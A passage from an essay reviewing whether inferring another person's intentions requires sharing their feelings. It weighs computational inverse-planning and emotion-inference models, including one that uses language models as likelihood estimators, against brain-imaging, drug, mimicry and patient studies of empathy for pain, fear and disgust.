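In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues applied inverse planning to a problem close to the driver's case, inferring whether one agent is trying to help or hinder another. Their model matched people's judgements better than a simpler one that relied on visual cues. But most models of this kind have treated people as points moving around a flat grid, which leaves out nearly everything a bystander sees.

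*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a jointed body and puts it among objects that can fall over. Its choice rule resembles the one above, except that plans become less likely as they take more energy. In one experiment, 60 people saw the first move in rearranging some toy blocks and judged which of two structures the builder was aiming for, or saw the start and finish and judged which move came first. The model's predictions correlated with their judgments at 0.88. In another experiment, people judged whether the builder had used one hand or two, and the correlation was 0.93. The model also did better than simple rules of thumb and GPT-5, though newer language models have since overtaken GPT-5. People tended to respond faster when the model predicted one answer more strongly (correlations with response time of −0.54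 and −0.59).

These correlations measure agreement with people, who can be wrong. In a block puzzle, the most common answer is probably right most of the time, but that is less safe to assume about a stranger's motives. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead measured how accurately their program inferred agents' goals. The program was accurate even when agents failed or doubled back, because it modeled them as planning a limited way ahead and then replanning.

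### Emotions the model represents but does not have

Block puzzles do not test whether a model can infer emotions such as anger. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018) noted in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* that researchers had done much less to model how people reason about emotions than about other mental states. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) extended inverse planning to emotions in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*.

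One study used a British game show in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money has no reason to split, yet real contestants split about half the time. An observer therefore has to consider other motives to explain their choices.

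From a player's choice, the model infers how much the player cares about money, about ending up worse off than the opponent, about taking more than a fair share, and about how all this looks to the audience. It also infers what the player expected the opponent to do. As in the roadside example, the model assumes that people are more likely to make choices that are better given their motives and expectations, and it uses Bayes' rule to infer those motives and expectations from the choice.

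Once the opponent's choice is known, the model computes appraisals, which are evaluations of an event against someone's goals and expectations. It compares the outcome with what the player wanted and expected, and with what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. It then converts these appraisals into predicted strengths of 20 emotions, using weights fitted to the predictions of 554 observers. Predicted envy, for example, rises when a player who hates being worse off falls further behind than expected. Observers thought a software engineer who had chosen to split would mind being exploited more than a city councillor would. When the opponent stole, both the observers and the model predicted more envy from the engineer.

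Houlihan and colleagues compared the model's predictions with those of 1,512 observers. The full model scored 0.854 for agreement, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.762 when they stopped it from learning about a player's motives from the player's choice, and 0.663 when they removed every motive except money. Inferring what people want therefore seems to account for a good part of how observers predict emotions, at least in this game. The study did not test whether the predictions matched what players felt.

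In the roadside case, such a model could represent a driver who cares about the car, did not expect a scrape and thinks the cyclist could have avoided it. It could then label the result "anger". This is not affective simulation, because the program has no anger of its own to reuse.

The model derives emotions from goals, but the bystander wants to infer goals from emotions, which Bayes' rule also permits. Suppose drivers who mean to confront are three times as likely to scowl as drivers who mean to help, and that for a given goal, scowling has no bearing on whether they fetch a kit. Scowling then lowers the probability that a driver who fetches the kit means to help from 0.88 to 0.71. The bystander can use the emotion as further evidence without having to share it.

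The hard part for the program is working out the "three times" figure. Houlihan (2022), in *A computational framework for emotion understanding*, argues that expressions are ambiguous on their own and that people interpret them in light of what they think is happening. A smile means something different on somebody handing over a present than on somebody stealing a wallet. The right figure for a scowl will therefore vary from one scene to the next.

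### Is the planner a theory or a simulation?

Researchers describe the planner inside inverse planning models in terms of both theory and simulation. Baker and colleagues call their model an intuitive theory of how agents behave. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, describe an observer who inverts their own way of turning beliefs and desires into actions, which sounds like simulation.

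Both descriptions use the same equations. Shah and colleagues state that their model specifies the problem people solve when they interpret an action, but leaves open the mental steps they use to solve it. A close match with human judgements is therefore poor evidence for either side of the philosophical dispute.

If simulation means reusing a mechanism, a program simulates drivers only if it also uses its planner for something else. A program that only interprets drivers is applying a theory of drivers. If engineers installed the same code in a rescue robot that used it to decide when to fetch its own first-aid kit, the robot would be simulating when it used the code to interpret a driver. It would still get 0.88, and it would not need to feel anything, because a planner can rank actions by assigning them numbers.

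Somebody typed the numbers 9 and 7 into the program. A human bystander could plausibly arrive at such values by imagining how it would feel to leave a bleeding cyclist in the road, or by drawing on memory or general knowledge. Inverse planning doesn't explain how people arrive at these values, so it doesn't rule out that they usually come from feeling.

### What behaviour alone leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot learn what people want from their behaviour alone, however much of it the observer sees. They divide a person into a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the actions, and many combinations of reward function and planner produce the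 same ones.

In the roadside example, reversing the signs of the values for the driver who wants to help makes fetching the kit worth −9 and walking straight over worth −7. If β is then set to −1, the driver tends to choose the worse option. Since −1 × −9 is 9 and −1 × −7 is 7, the chance of fetching the kit is still 0.88.

This reversed driver makes the same choices as the driver who wants to confront. Only the difference between the two values affects the choice, so adding 16 to both −9 and −7 changes nothing and gives 7 and 9, the values of the driver who wants to confront. The kit is therefore equally good evidence for a competent helper and for somebody who wants a confrontation but reliably does the wrong thing to get one. A bystander who considered β = 1 and β = −1 equally likely, whatever the goal, would learn nothing from the kit and would stay at 0.5.

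It is hard to justify rejecting the second driver from behaviour alone, even though everyone would. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and reversing two signs adds almost nothing to that length. Some absurd explanations, such as a person who wants nothing and just happens to act that way, are about as simple as any can be. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than these, because it has to specify human biases in detail.

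Even examining a person's internal reasoning may not reveal what they want. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, in which case she works out the odds from her cards and calls when she expects to win. Or she may want to please him by letting him win, in which case she judges his confidence and calls when she expects to lose. Reading her algorithm would show an observer which goal she had only if the observer already knew what its variables stood for.

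### Where the missing assumptions come from

People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

One explanation, which fits well with simulation theory, is that people base these assumptions on their own psychology. The bystander wants the sorts of things that drivers want, pursues them in a similar way, and assumes the driver is the same kind of creature, so the bystander never considers the backwards driver. This would explain why people tend to agree about each other's motives, and perhaps also why they see motives in storms and stock markets, where the assumptions don't apply.

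But the proof doesn't show that the assumptions have to come from there, let alone from emotions. The assumption that people mostly do what gets them what they want rules out the backwards driver. Evolution could have built that assumption into a tacit theory, and programmers write it into inverse-planning models by making β positive. They can also include human failings, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did with limited planning.

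A machine could also learn many of the assumptions from data richer than raw behaviour. Given enough scenes labelled with what the person wanted, it could learn the concept of wanting as it would any other category with fuzzy edges. The labels already contain human interpretation, so the machine would be taking the assumptions from people rather than doing without them, but using an interpretation doesn't require sharing the feelings behind it.

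Gelpí and colleagues used a language model to estimate likelihoods for Bayesian inference about an agent's preferences. In their example, the agent walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and goes back to a Chinese one, without trying the Mexican one. The natural conclusion is that the agent likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was asked directly to weigh 20 candidate explanations, it gave this ranking a probability of 1.2 per cent. The ranking got 48.4 per cent when GPT-4o only estimated how likely each move was under each explanation, and Bayes' rule was used to calculate the probability of each explanation. If the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent still walked away, the figure fell to 0.3 per cent, as it should. The language model estimated the likelihoods from what it had learned in training, so nobody had to enter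 values for each move by hand.

### Does a machine need human-like feelings to infer human intent?

Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a machine needs at least something like feelings to infer human intentions. They describe a machine that uses the same internal symbol for doing something and for seeing somebody else do it, by analogy with mirror neurons. When the machine sees a person suffering, the symbol brings back its own experiences of suffering, and it infers that the person wants the suffering to stop. To have such experiences, it needs built-in drives that approximate human pleasure, pain and hunger. They conclude that one agent can correctly infer what another intends only if the two have similar compulsions and comparable past experiences.

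The conclusion follows from their definition of inferring intent as explaining someone's behaviour in terms of one's own goals. A machine that worked like this and whose only goal concerned paintwork would infer that every driver wanted an apology. An inverse planner avoids this error by representing the driver's values separately from its own. It can reach 0.88 without needing a first-aid kit itself, and Houlihan's model predicts a contestant's envy without having any desire for the money. *Towards Empathetic Planning* (2019) takes the same approach to giving assistance. Its planner uses a representation of a person's beliefs and emotional state, and its designers set out to model only the cognitive side of empathy.

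Bennett and Maruyama concede that a machine without human-like drives could still watch how people react, connect those reactions with its symbols and infer something of what people are experiencing, provided that the reactions mattered to its own objectives. They see this mainly as a way to give the machine better drives later, but the machine would already be inferring people's feelings without sharing them. They also make no claim about consciousness. They use "drive" to mean a function that the machine tries to maximise, so even their full design might not feel anything.

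The existing models are weak evidence about harder cases because they choose between a few goals in simple settings, and most of their scores measure agreement with human observers. A defender of Bennett and Maruyama could point out that people with feelings chose the candidate motives, wrote the text and labelled the emotions. Perhaps nobody could have built these systems without human feelings to draw on. But the general claim that inferring intentions requires feelings is about the system making the inference, and a program can use its makers' knowledge of anger without feeling anger itself.

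## Brain scans and experiments on healthy volunteers

A bystander watching the driver can draw on their own anger, which a program doesn't have. Neuroscientists first looked for signs that people use such feelings by scanning volunteers to see whether the brain areas active during their own disgust or pain also responded to other people's. Later they changed what volunteers felt and measured whether their responses to others changed too. Most of these experiments measure how strongly people react to someone else's pain, which doesn't directly test whether they judge an intention correctly.

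### Cells that respond to doing and watching

Much of the interest in overlap began with the discovery of mirror neurons in macaques in the early 1990s. Researchers were recording from single cells in the premotor cortex, an area that helps to plan movements, and found cells that fired both when a monkey grasped something and when it watched an experimenter do so. According to *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System*, even the sound of an action in the dark can make them fire. Some also fire when the end of the action is out of sight, which suggests that they respond to the action's purpose as well as its appearance.

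The term "mirror" is a little misleading. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* points out that the cells active when a monkey acts only partly overlap with those active when it watches. Some cells respond to the sound of tearing paper. Monkeys did not evolve to tear paper, so they have presumably learned at least some of these associations. *Learning to understand others' actions* argues that mirror neurons could develop through such learning and still help an animal interpret what others do.

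Single-cell evidence for mirrored feeling, as opposed to mirrored grasping, comes from rats. *Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes cells in the rat's anterior cingulate cortex, an area towards the front of the brain that responds to pain. These cells became more active when the rat saw another animal in pain. Rats also become more sensitive to pain after spending time with an injured cage mate, but not with an injured stranger. This resembles emotional contagion, which doesn't require the watching rat to judge anything about the other one.

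### Shared activity for disgust and pain

Researchers can rarely record from single cells in people, so they mostly rely on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen. Using fMRI, Wicker and colleagues found in 2003 that the left anterior insula responded both to foul smells and to films of disgusted faces. In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues published a similar study of pain.

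*Neural Mechanisms With Respect to Different Paradigms and Relevant Regulatory Factors* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes how Singer's team recruited 16 couples and scanned the women. Sometimes the woman received a painful electric shock, and sometimes her partner received one on the back of his hand. The anterior insula on both sides, part of the anterior cingulate cortex, the cerebellum and the brainstem responded to her own pain and to his. The response in the insula and cingulate was stronger in women with higher empathy ratings. A later meta-analysis, which combined brain maps from nine studies and the locations of brain activity reported in 32, confirmed that the insula and cingulate areas are the core of the response to other people's pain.

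Both areas seem to deal with how unpleasant pain is. Other areas handle where the pain is and what it feels like, and these respond to someone else's pain mainly when the observer sees the injured body part. But they also respond, less strongly, to pictures of unharmed hands. So the overlap, if real, is mostly in the unpleasantness and much less in the sensation.

Singer's volunteers did not have to work out what was happening, because a signal told each woman when her partner was about to be shocked. The activity in her insula could therefore have been a reaction to something she already knew. Similarly, a bystander at the roadside might feel alarmed because they have already concluded that the cyclist is hurt, in which case the alarm did not help them reach that conclusion.

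### Does the same area mean the same mechanism?

Under the combined definition of simulation, a woman simulates her partner's pain only if she reuses the mechanism that produces her own pain. Overlapping activity on a brain scan is weak evidence of this reuse. Xiang and colleagues note that the signal from one spot often comes from several different groups of neurons, so two separate mechanisms that are close together could look like one.

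The insula and cingulate also respond to many things besides pain. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 imaging studies in which these areas were among the most often active, whatever the task. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* (Riečanský and Lamm, 2019) describes findings that suggest the core pain areas may register how intense or attention-grabbing a stimulus is, rather than how painful. Even people born unable to feel pain show activity in these areas when they see others hurt.

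Krishnan and colleagues tried to get round this by looking at fine patterns of activity across the whole brain. They applied three levels of painful heat to the forearms and feet of 28 volunteers. They also showed the volunteers pictures of injured hands and feet and asked them to imagine the injuries happening to their own bodies. The volunteers rated the intensity after every trial. Krishnan and colleagues then tested two patterns, one that earlier studies had tied to felt pain and a new one that they trained to predict the ratings of the pictures.

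| | Told high from low heat | Told worse from milder pictured injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern for felt pain | 100% of volunteers | 32% |
| Pattern for observed pain | 64% | 100% |

Neither 32 nor 64 per cent was reliably different from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The pattern for observed pain also depended on different areas, including several that people use when thinking about others' thoughts and intentions. Within the insula and cingulate, a pattern that predicted one kind of pain failed to predict the other.

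This result is a problem for simulation theory because the volunteers did what simulation theorists describe. They imagined themselves in the other person's place, but the pattern for their own pain did not track what they imagined. Perhaps imagining pain doesn't reuse the mechanism for feeling it. If so, imagining pain would not count as simulating it under the combined definition, even if it seems like simulation to the person doing it.

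Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017), in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, attribute Krishnan and colleagues' result to the instructions, which encouraged people to think about the injuries rather than just react to them. In the 2017 study, volunteers only had to spot left hands among pictures of hands, some of them in pain. A pattern analysis found that felt and seen pain did overlap in the insula. But Krishnan and colleagues also ran a study in which 15 people simply looked at the pictures. The pattern for felt pain still responded more to real shocks than to pictured pain in all 15. The pattern for observed pain responded more to the pictures in only 73 per cent, which is not significant in a group this small.

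Another reply is that the shared activity, if it exists, is unlikely to reflect only general distress. *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues share common and process-specific neural representations* reports a pattern of brain activity that appeared when people saw injuries or pained faces, but not when they saw upsetting pictures that did not show pain.

Krishnan and colleagues concede that their method was not the most sensitive way to find shared patterns. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* says that a close link between felt and observed pain was once the consensus but now faces serious challenges, and scans alone seem unlikely to settle the question.

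### Dulling the observer's own pain

A better test is to change how much pain people feel and see whether their response to someone else's pain also changes. It should if feeling pain and responding to another person's pain depend on the same mechanism.

Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, did this with a dummy painkiller. Believing in such a pill reduces pain for many people, an effect known as placebo analgesia. The researchers induced it in 49 volunteers but not in 53 others. Each volunteer then received electric shocks and watched another person in the room receive them. They rated how painful their own shocks and the other person's were, and how unpleasant it felt to watch.

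In a second experiment, all 50 volunteers took the dummy painkiller, and half also took naltrexone, which blocks the receptors through which the body's own opioids relieve pain. If placebo analgesia reduces empathy through those opioids, naltrexone should restore empathy.

In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) gave naltrexone without any dummy painkiller. They tested 35 people twice, once with the drug and once with an inactive pill, and told them that both pills would improve the scanner's signal. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which pill was which.

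The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations, which measure how much scores normally vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | Own pain | Other person's pain | Own unpleasantness when watching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dummy painkiller, compared with none | Down 0.79 | Down 0.52 | Down 0.44 |
| Dummy painkiller plus naltrexone, compared with dummy painkiller alone | Up 0.62 | Up 0.70 | Up 0.63 |
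| Naltrexone alone, compared with inactive pill | Down 0.43 | Down 0.21 (not significant) | Down 0.36 |

In the 2015 scans, activity in the insula and cingulate fell along with the ratings, both for the volunteers' own pain and for the other person's. This is much stronger evidence than overlapping brain activity alone, because the researchers caused the change. It suggests that people's own pain system affects how they respond to other people's pain and how bad they think it is.

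The experiment doesn't show that the pain system makes people's ratings more accurate, because Rütgen and colleagues had no correct answer to compare the ratings with. They had told the volunteers that the pill left the other person's pain unchanged, so the lower ratings look like a mistake. But if people normally overestimate the pain of a shock to somebody else, the dummy painkiller could have improved their judgement.

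Expectations can also distort the ratings. Someone who thinks they have taken a strong painkiller may rate all shocks as milder without feeling anything different on the other person's behalf. Braunstein and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid this. They predicted that naltrexone would make the shocks more painful, because it blocks the body's own pain relief, but the volunteers reported less pain. The volunteers also found it less unpleasant to watch the other person, though their ratings of that person's pain did not clearly change.

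That is what one would expect if sharing a feeling and judging it are partly separate. In most experiments, psilocybin, MDMA and alcohol have also changed how much people feel for others without changing how well they identify what others feel. In one study, LSD changed both. But 0.21 and 0.36 are not very far apart, and with 35 people the researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 0.43 or more, so they could easily have missed a modest effect on judgement.

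All these placebo and naltrexone experiments come from one laboratory in Vienna, and Braunstein and colleagues say the placebo findings still await independent replication. Researchers elsewhere have reported similar effects with the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). It is also unclear how much of the pain response people share. *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect* (Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues, 2021) compared pain with unpleasant touch and found evidence for an opioid effect specific to pain. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested people selected because they respond well to placebos, and found that a placebo reduced their response to pictures of pain in the posterior insula, which deals with sensation. But *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) found no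 such effect on the sensory response.

A smaller study using hypnosis found similar results. Braboszcz and colleagues hypnotised 20 people to numb the right hand and analysed the scans of 17. Under hypnosis, the volunteers reported pain at a temperature about 1.3 degrees higher. Pictures of hands in pain normally produced a response in the amygdala and anterior insula, but this response largely disappeared under hypnosis. The volunteers' response to rare, attention-grabbing pictures did not weaken, so they had not simply become drowsy. The researchers could not collect ratings of the pictured pain or check whether anyone had misjudged it. The only task they scored was spotting left hands, and hypnosis did not significantly affect performance.

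### Blocking mimicry and stimulating the brain

People tend to copy the expressions they see, usually without noticing. If copying a scowl helps people feel anger and so recognise it, then holding their faces still should make them worse at recognising it. Recognition of expressions is easier to score than pain, because researchers can decide in advance which emotion a face shows.

In 2007 Lindsay Oberman and colleagues had volunteers bite on a pen, which keeps some of the facial muscles busy. The volunteers became worse at recognising some expressions, happiness most of all. In 2011 David Neal and Tanya Chartrand compared people who had received Botox, which weakens facial muscles, with people who had received a cosmetic filler, which doesn't. The Botox group did somewhat worse at choosing the right emotion for photographs of eyes.

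These experiments did measure accuracy, and they support the claim that people often use their own bodies to read emotions. But the volunteers with stiff faces still recognised many expressions, so mimicry seems to help without being essential. The people in the Botox study had chosen their own treatments, so the two groups could have differed in other ways. In both experiments, the volunteers named emotions rather than inferring intentions.

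Brain stimulation studies have mostly measured reactions. Xiang and colleagues describe a study in which Alessio Avenanti and colleagues used transcranial magnetic stimulation, a magnetic pulse through the skull that briefly activates or disrupts the brain beneath it. A pulse over the motor cortex makes a muscle twitch. When volunteers watched a needle pierce a muscle in someone's hand, the twitch in their own matching muscle became smaller, and it shrank more in people who rated the pain as more intense. So the observer's body prepares for a similar injury, at least in this rather extreme case.

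Other researchers have passed a weak current through the scalp over the prefrontal cortex, which helps to regulate emotion. Compared with sham stimulation, this reduced the negative feelings volunteers reported and how much pain they said they saw in others. As with the dummy painkiller, nobody knows whether their reports became more or less accurate.

### Mistaking other people for oneself

People's mistakes are also evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simulation theorists think that people attribute their own current state to others unless they notice a relevant difference. If people fail to keep their own knowledge and preferences out of the simulation, they should make egocentric errors. People often make such errors, for example by assuming that others know what they know.

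The placebo results fit this pattern, since volunteers who were comfortable themselves thought that someone else was more comfortable too. In the University of Vienna's *Reducing our own pain is also reducing empathy for pain in others*, senior researcher Claus Lamm says the findings help explain why empathy can go wrong.

Giorgia Silani and colleagues tested for an emotional version of the error in 2013. They had pairs of volunteers touch pleasant or unpleasant materials at the same time, while pictures showed each volunteer what both were supposedly touching. When one had a pleasant experience and the other an unpleasant one, volunteers rated their partner's feelings as closer to their own. This shift grew when the researchers used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the right supramarginal gyrus, an area towards the back of the brain that seems to help people separate their own feelings from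 other people's.

This comes closer to measuring accuracy, because the researchers knew what the partner was touching, but the volunteers' emotions made their judgements worse. A bystander who has just had a row at work might overestimate the driver's anger for the same reason. Someone with weaker emotions might avoid that mistake but would presumably make others.

Egocentric emotional errors also aren't clear evidence of simulation. The volunteers' own pleasure influenced their judgement of someone else, but they may not have re-created that person's feelings. Theory-theorists can explain the error too, because a person whose theory includes the rule "other people generally feel as I do" will make the same mistake. The rule is fairly reliable, since people are so alike.

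Rebecca Saxe argued in 2005 that a mistaken theory of how minds work explains some errors in judging other people's thoughts better than simulation does. Young children often expect a person who doesn't know where something is to look in the wrong place. A child who simulated not knowing would presumably guess, and sometimes guess right. The children seem to apply a rule that ignorant people get things wrong.

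Adults also make errors of this kind. In 1999, Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked married people how much responsibility they had for various good and bad things in their marriage, and how much their spouse would claim. People expected their spouse to take too much credit and too little blame, but husbands and wives both tended to claim too much of both. Their predictions should have been closer if they had consulted their own minds, so they seem to have relied on a cynical theory about other people. A bystander with the same theory would be too quick to assume that the driver has come about the paintwork.

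A simulation theorist can answer that a good simulation also gives wrong answers when its inputs are wrong. That explains some cases, such as a bystander who never noticed the scrape, but it works less well for the married couples, who knew each other and the marriage about as well as anyone could. The most likely explanation for both kinds of error is that people use both methods.

Neither kind needs emotion. Rodriguez, Montandon and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive and Emotional Determinants of Automatic Perspective Taking in Healthy Adults*, asked 91 men to say how many disks on the walls of a room they could see, or how many a figure in the room could see. In tasks like this, people are slower to report the figure's view when their own differs. They are also slower to report their own view when the figure's differs, and it is less obvious why simulation would cause that.

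Rodriguez and colleagues found that measures of attention predicted the size of both effects, but alexithymia, which is difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions, did not. However, the volunteers averaged 40.6 on an alexithymia scale where 61 is the cut-off, so the sample probably included few people with serious difficulty. Counting disks is also very different from judging anger. The study shows at most that people can confuse their own point of view with someone else's for reasons unrelated to feeling.

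### The few experiments on intentions

Only two experiments in this section disrupted part of the brain and then scored how well people judged intentions. Both concerned hand movements, and neither changed an emotion. They grew out of the claim that mirror neurons allow people to understand what others are trying to do.

*Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System* made an influential case for that claim. The researchers scanned 23 people while they watched a hand grasp a cup, sometimes in a setting that suggested drinking or clearing up. Mirror areas responded more strongly when the setting suggested a purpose, but this doesn't show that people use those areas to infer the purpose. The philosopher Pierre Jacob has suggested that people first infer the intention by other means, and the mirror system then predicts the next movement.

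Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, complains that researchers have used "action understanding" to mean perceiving a movement, identifying its goal or inferring an intention in context. Evidence that mirror neurons play a role in one of these can then be mistaken for evidence that they play a role in the others.

*Understanding intentions from actions* describes one of the two experiments. Emmanuele Tidoni and colleagues showed volunteers an actor whose movements were either truthful or meant to deceive, with slight differences between the two. They then used magnetic stimulation to suppress the left inferior frontal gyrus, which is part of the human mirror system. The volunteers became worse at telling whether the actor meant to deceive, but no worse at an equally difficult visual task. Suppressing the left temporo-parietal junction,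 an area used in thinking about beliefs, made no difference.

In the other experiment, Thompson and colleagues disrupted the same frontal area while volunteers identified either what a hand was doing or why. They concluded that the area contributes to identifying actions but not intentions. They suggest that earlier studies disagreed because an observer often has to identify an action before identifying the intention behind it, so a problem with recognising actions can look like a problem with understanding intentions.

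The two results can be reconciled. In Tidoni's task, fine details of the actor's movement revealed the deception, so anything that interfered with seeing those details would also interfere with judging the intention. In Thompson's task, volunteers needed more information than the sight of a hand turning something to decide whether the person meant to open it.

Recordings from individual cells in people also suggest a limited role for mirroring in the motor cortex. *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions in Human Posterior Parietal and Motor Cortex* (Bougou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from two people with paralysis who had electrodes in their brains. Activity in the motor cortex clearly reflected the hand movements they intended to make, but overlapped only weakly with the activity recorded when they watched someone else's hand movements. The overlap was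 much stronger in the superior parietal lobule, further back in the brain. *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons?*, a survey of research from 1996 to 2024, describes how claims about mirror neurons have generally become more cautious, partly in response to critics such as Gregory Hickok.

The mirror system probably helps the bystander most when the clue is how the driver moves, as when a hand starts to close into a fist. It should help much less when the clue is a scraped door or a first-aid kit.

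## Patients who lack an emotion, a sensation or a facial expression

A placebo painkiller only temporarily reduces a volunteer's pain. Brain damage and some inherited conditions permanently take away much more, so they allow a stricter test. If people have to feel some anger to recognise it in others, then someone who cannot feel anger should fail to recognise it.

A patient who lacks the emotion but still passes this test is a clear counterexample. Failing is much weaker evidence that the emotion is needed, because one injury can damage two abilities that don't depend on each other. A stroke, for example, can take away both speech and the use of the right hand, though speech doesn't depend on the hand. How much of the emotion remains also matters, since a patient who still feels a little disgust may feel enough to simulate it.

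### Fear, anger and disgust

In 2005 Alvin Goldman and Chandra Sripada collected cases in which people who had trouble feeling an emotion also had trouble recognising it in faces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that simulation best explains these paired deficits. A theory-theorist has to explain why stored knowledge about fear disappears along with fear while knowledge about other emotions survives.

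The best-known case involving fear is a woman called SM. A rare genetic disease destroyed her amygdala, a structure deep in each half of the brain that is important in fear. She shows little fear of snakes, spiders or horror films, and in 1994 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reported that she had great difficulty recognising fear in faces.

In 2005 Adolphs and colleagues found a different explanation for SM's trouble recognising fear in faces. She hardly looked at people's eyes, where fear shows most clearly. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear about as well as healthy people did, but she went back to missing it when they stopped telling her. Since being told where to look doesn't restore the capacity to feel fear, her problem with faces seems to have come from where she looked rather than from her lack of fear. In 2007 Anthony Atkinson and colleagues also found that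 two people with amygdala damage could recognise fear from body postures and movements.

A simulation theorist can answer that SM isn't completely fearless. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues had her and two other patients with the same damage breathe air rich in carbon dioxide, and all three panicked. Some way of producing fear had survived the damage, but nobody has shown that SM uses it to read faces.

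Anger is the emotion that matters most at the roadside, but the evidence on it is the weakest and comes from a drug rather than an injury. In 2002 Andrew Lawrence and colleagues gave healthy volunteers sulpiride, which blocks some of the brain's dopamine receptors. The volunteers became worse at recognising anger in faces, but not other emotions. Animal experiments link dopamine to aggression, so the drug may have weakened the volunteers' own anger, though this is a guess.

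For disgust, Goldman relied on two patients, NK and B, who had extensive damage to the insula and trouble recognising disgust in faces, but not other emotions. Barlassina (2012), in *Simulation is not enough*, accepts Goldman's conclusion about faces but thinks these two cases support it poorly, because it isn't clear that either patient had lost the feeling of disgust. The researchers who studied B judged his feelings from their everyday dealings with him. NK filled in a questionnaire, which measures what someone knows about disgust better than what they feel.

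### Huntington's disease and the headless man

Barlassina finds better evidence in Huntington's disease, an inherited condition that gradually damages movement, thinking and emotion. In one experiment, people with the disease did not react normally to a smell like vomit or the taste of ketchup mixed with yogurt. They could smell as well as other people, and they rated pleasant smells and tastes normally, so the problem seems to have been with disgust. Several studies have found that people with Huntington's are also bad at recognising disgust in faces. This is true even of people who carry the gene but have no symptoms yet, and the carriers whose insula has shrunk most have the most difficulty.

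Hillel Aviezer and colleagues then tested 21 people in the early stages of the disease. As expected, the patients did badly when they saw a disgusted face on its own and had to choose from six emotions. But when they saw a picture of a man holding a pair of dirty underwear at arm's length, with his head cropped out, they recognised his disgust as well as healthy people did.

Barlassina argues that no kind of simulation can explain this. If the patients don't produce disgust normally, they can't be catching it from the picture. They can't be imagining the man's disgust either, because on Goldman's account imagining an emotion means producing a faint version of it. They might be copying the man's posture in their heads, but the same posture wouldn't suggest disgust if he were holding a pencil. Barlassina concludes that the patients infer the man's disgust from their knowledge that dirty underwear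 disgusts people.

People with Huntington's seem to know which situations are disgusting, with some gaps. When asked for examples, they gave fewer than other people and tended to describe immoral behaviour. Healthy people called pictures of injuries disgusting, but the patients sorted them under sadness or fear. Still, every patient in the same study recognised that a cockroach on leftover pizza was disgusting, and all but one said the same of a soiled toilet.

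The weak point of Barlassina's argument is that it treats blunted disgust as no disgust. The patients reacted less than other people in the tests, so some of them may have had enough disgust left to imagine holding the underwear. But then it is hard to see why the remaining disgust didn't help them with faces. One cropped photograph and a list of six emotions are also limited evidence, particularly as another study found that people with Huntington's had trouble recognising emotions from body language. On balance, Barlassina still seems right that people recognise disgust in a face partly by coming to feel it themselves, and in a scene by knowing what disgusts people.

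The ability these patients keep is the more useful one for reading intentions. Barlassina points out that a disgusted face alone doesn't show what the person is disgusted by, but the scene around it usually does. Likewise, the driver's angry face doesn't show whether the anger is at the cyclist or the van.

### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) mentions a woman who often noticed that she was burning herself only when she smelled her flesh. Unlike SM, who felt fear before she lost it, people like her have never had the feeling they would need to reuse to simulate another person's pain.

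In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 people born unable to feel pain. They judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people, and gave similar ratings to painful events described in words. But when they watched videos of injuries in which nobody grimaced or cried out, they rated the pain lower than the comparison group did. Patients who scored lower on emotional empathy underestimated the pain more. Having felt pain therefore seems to help people judge it when the injury is the only clue.

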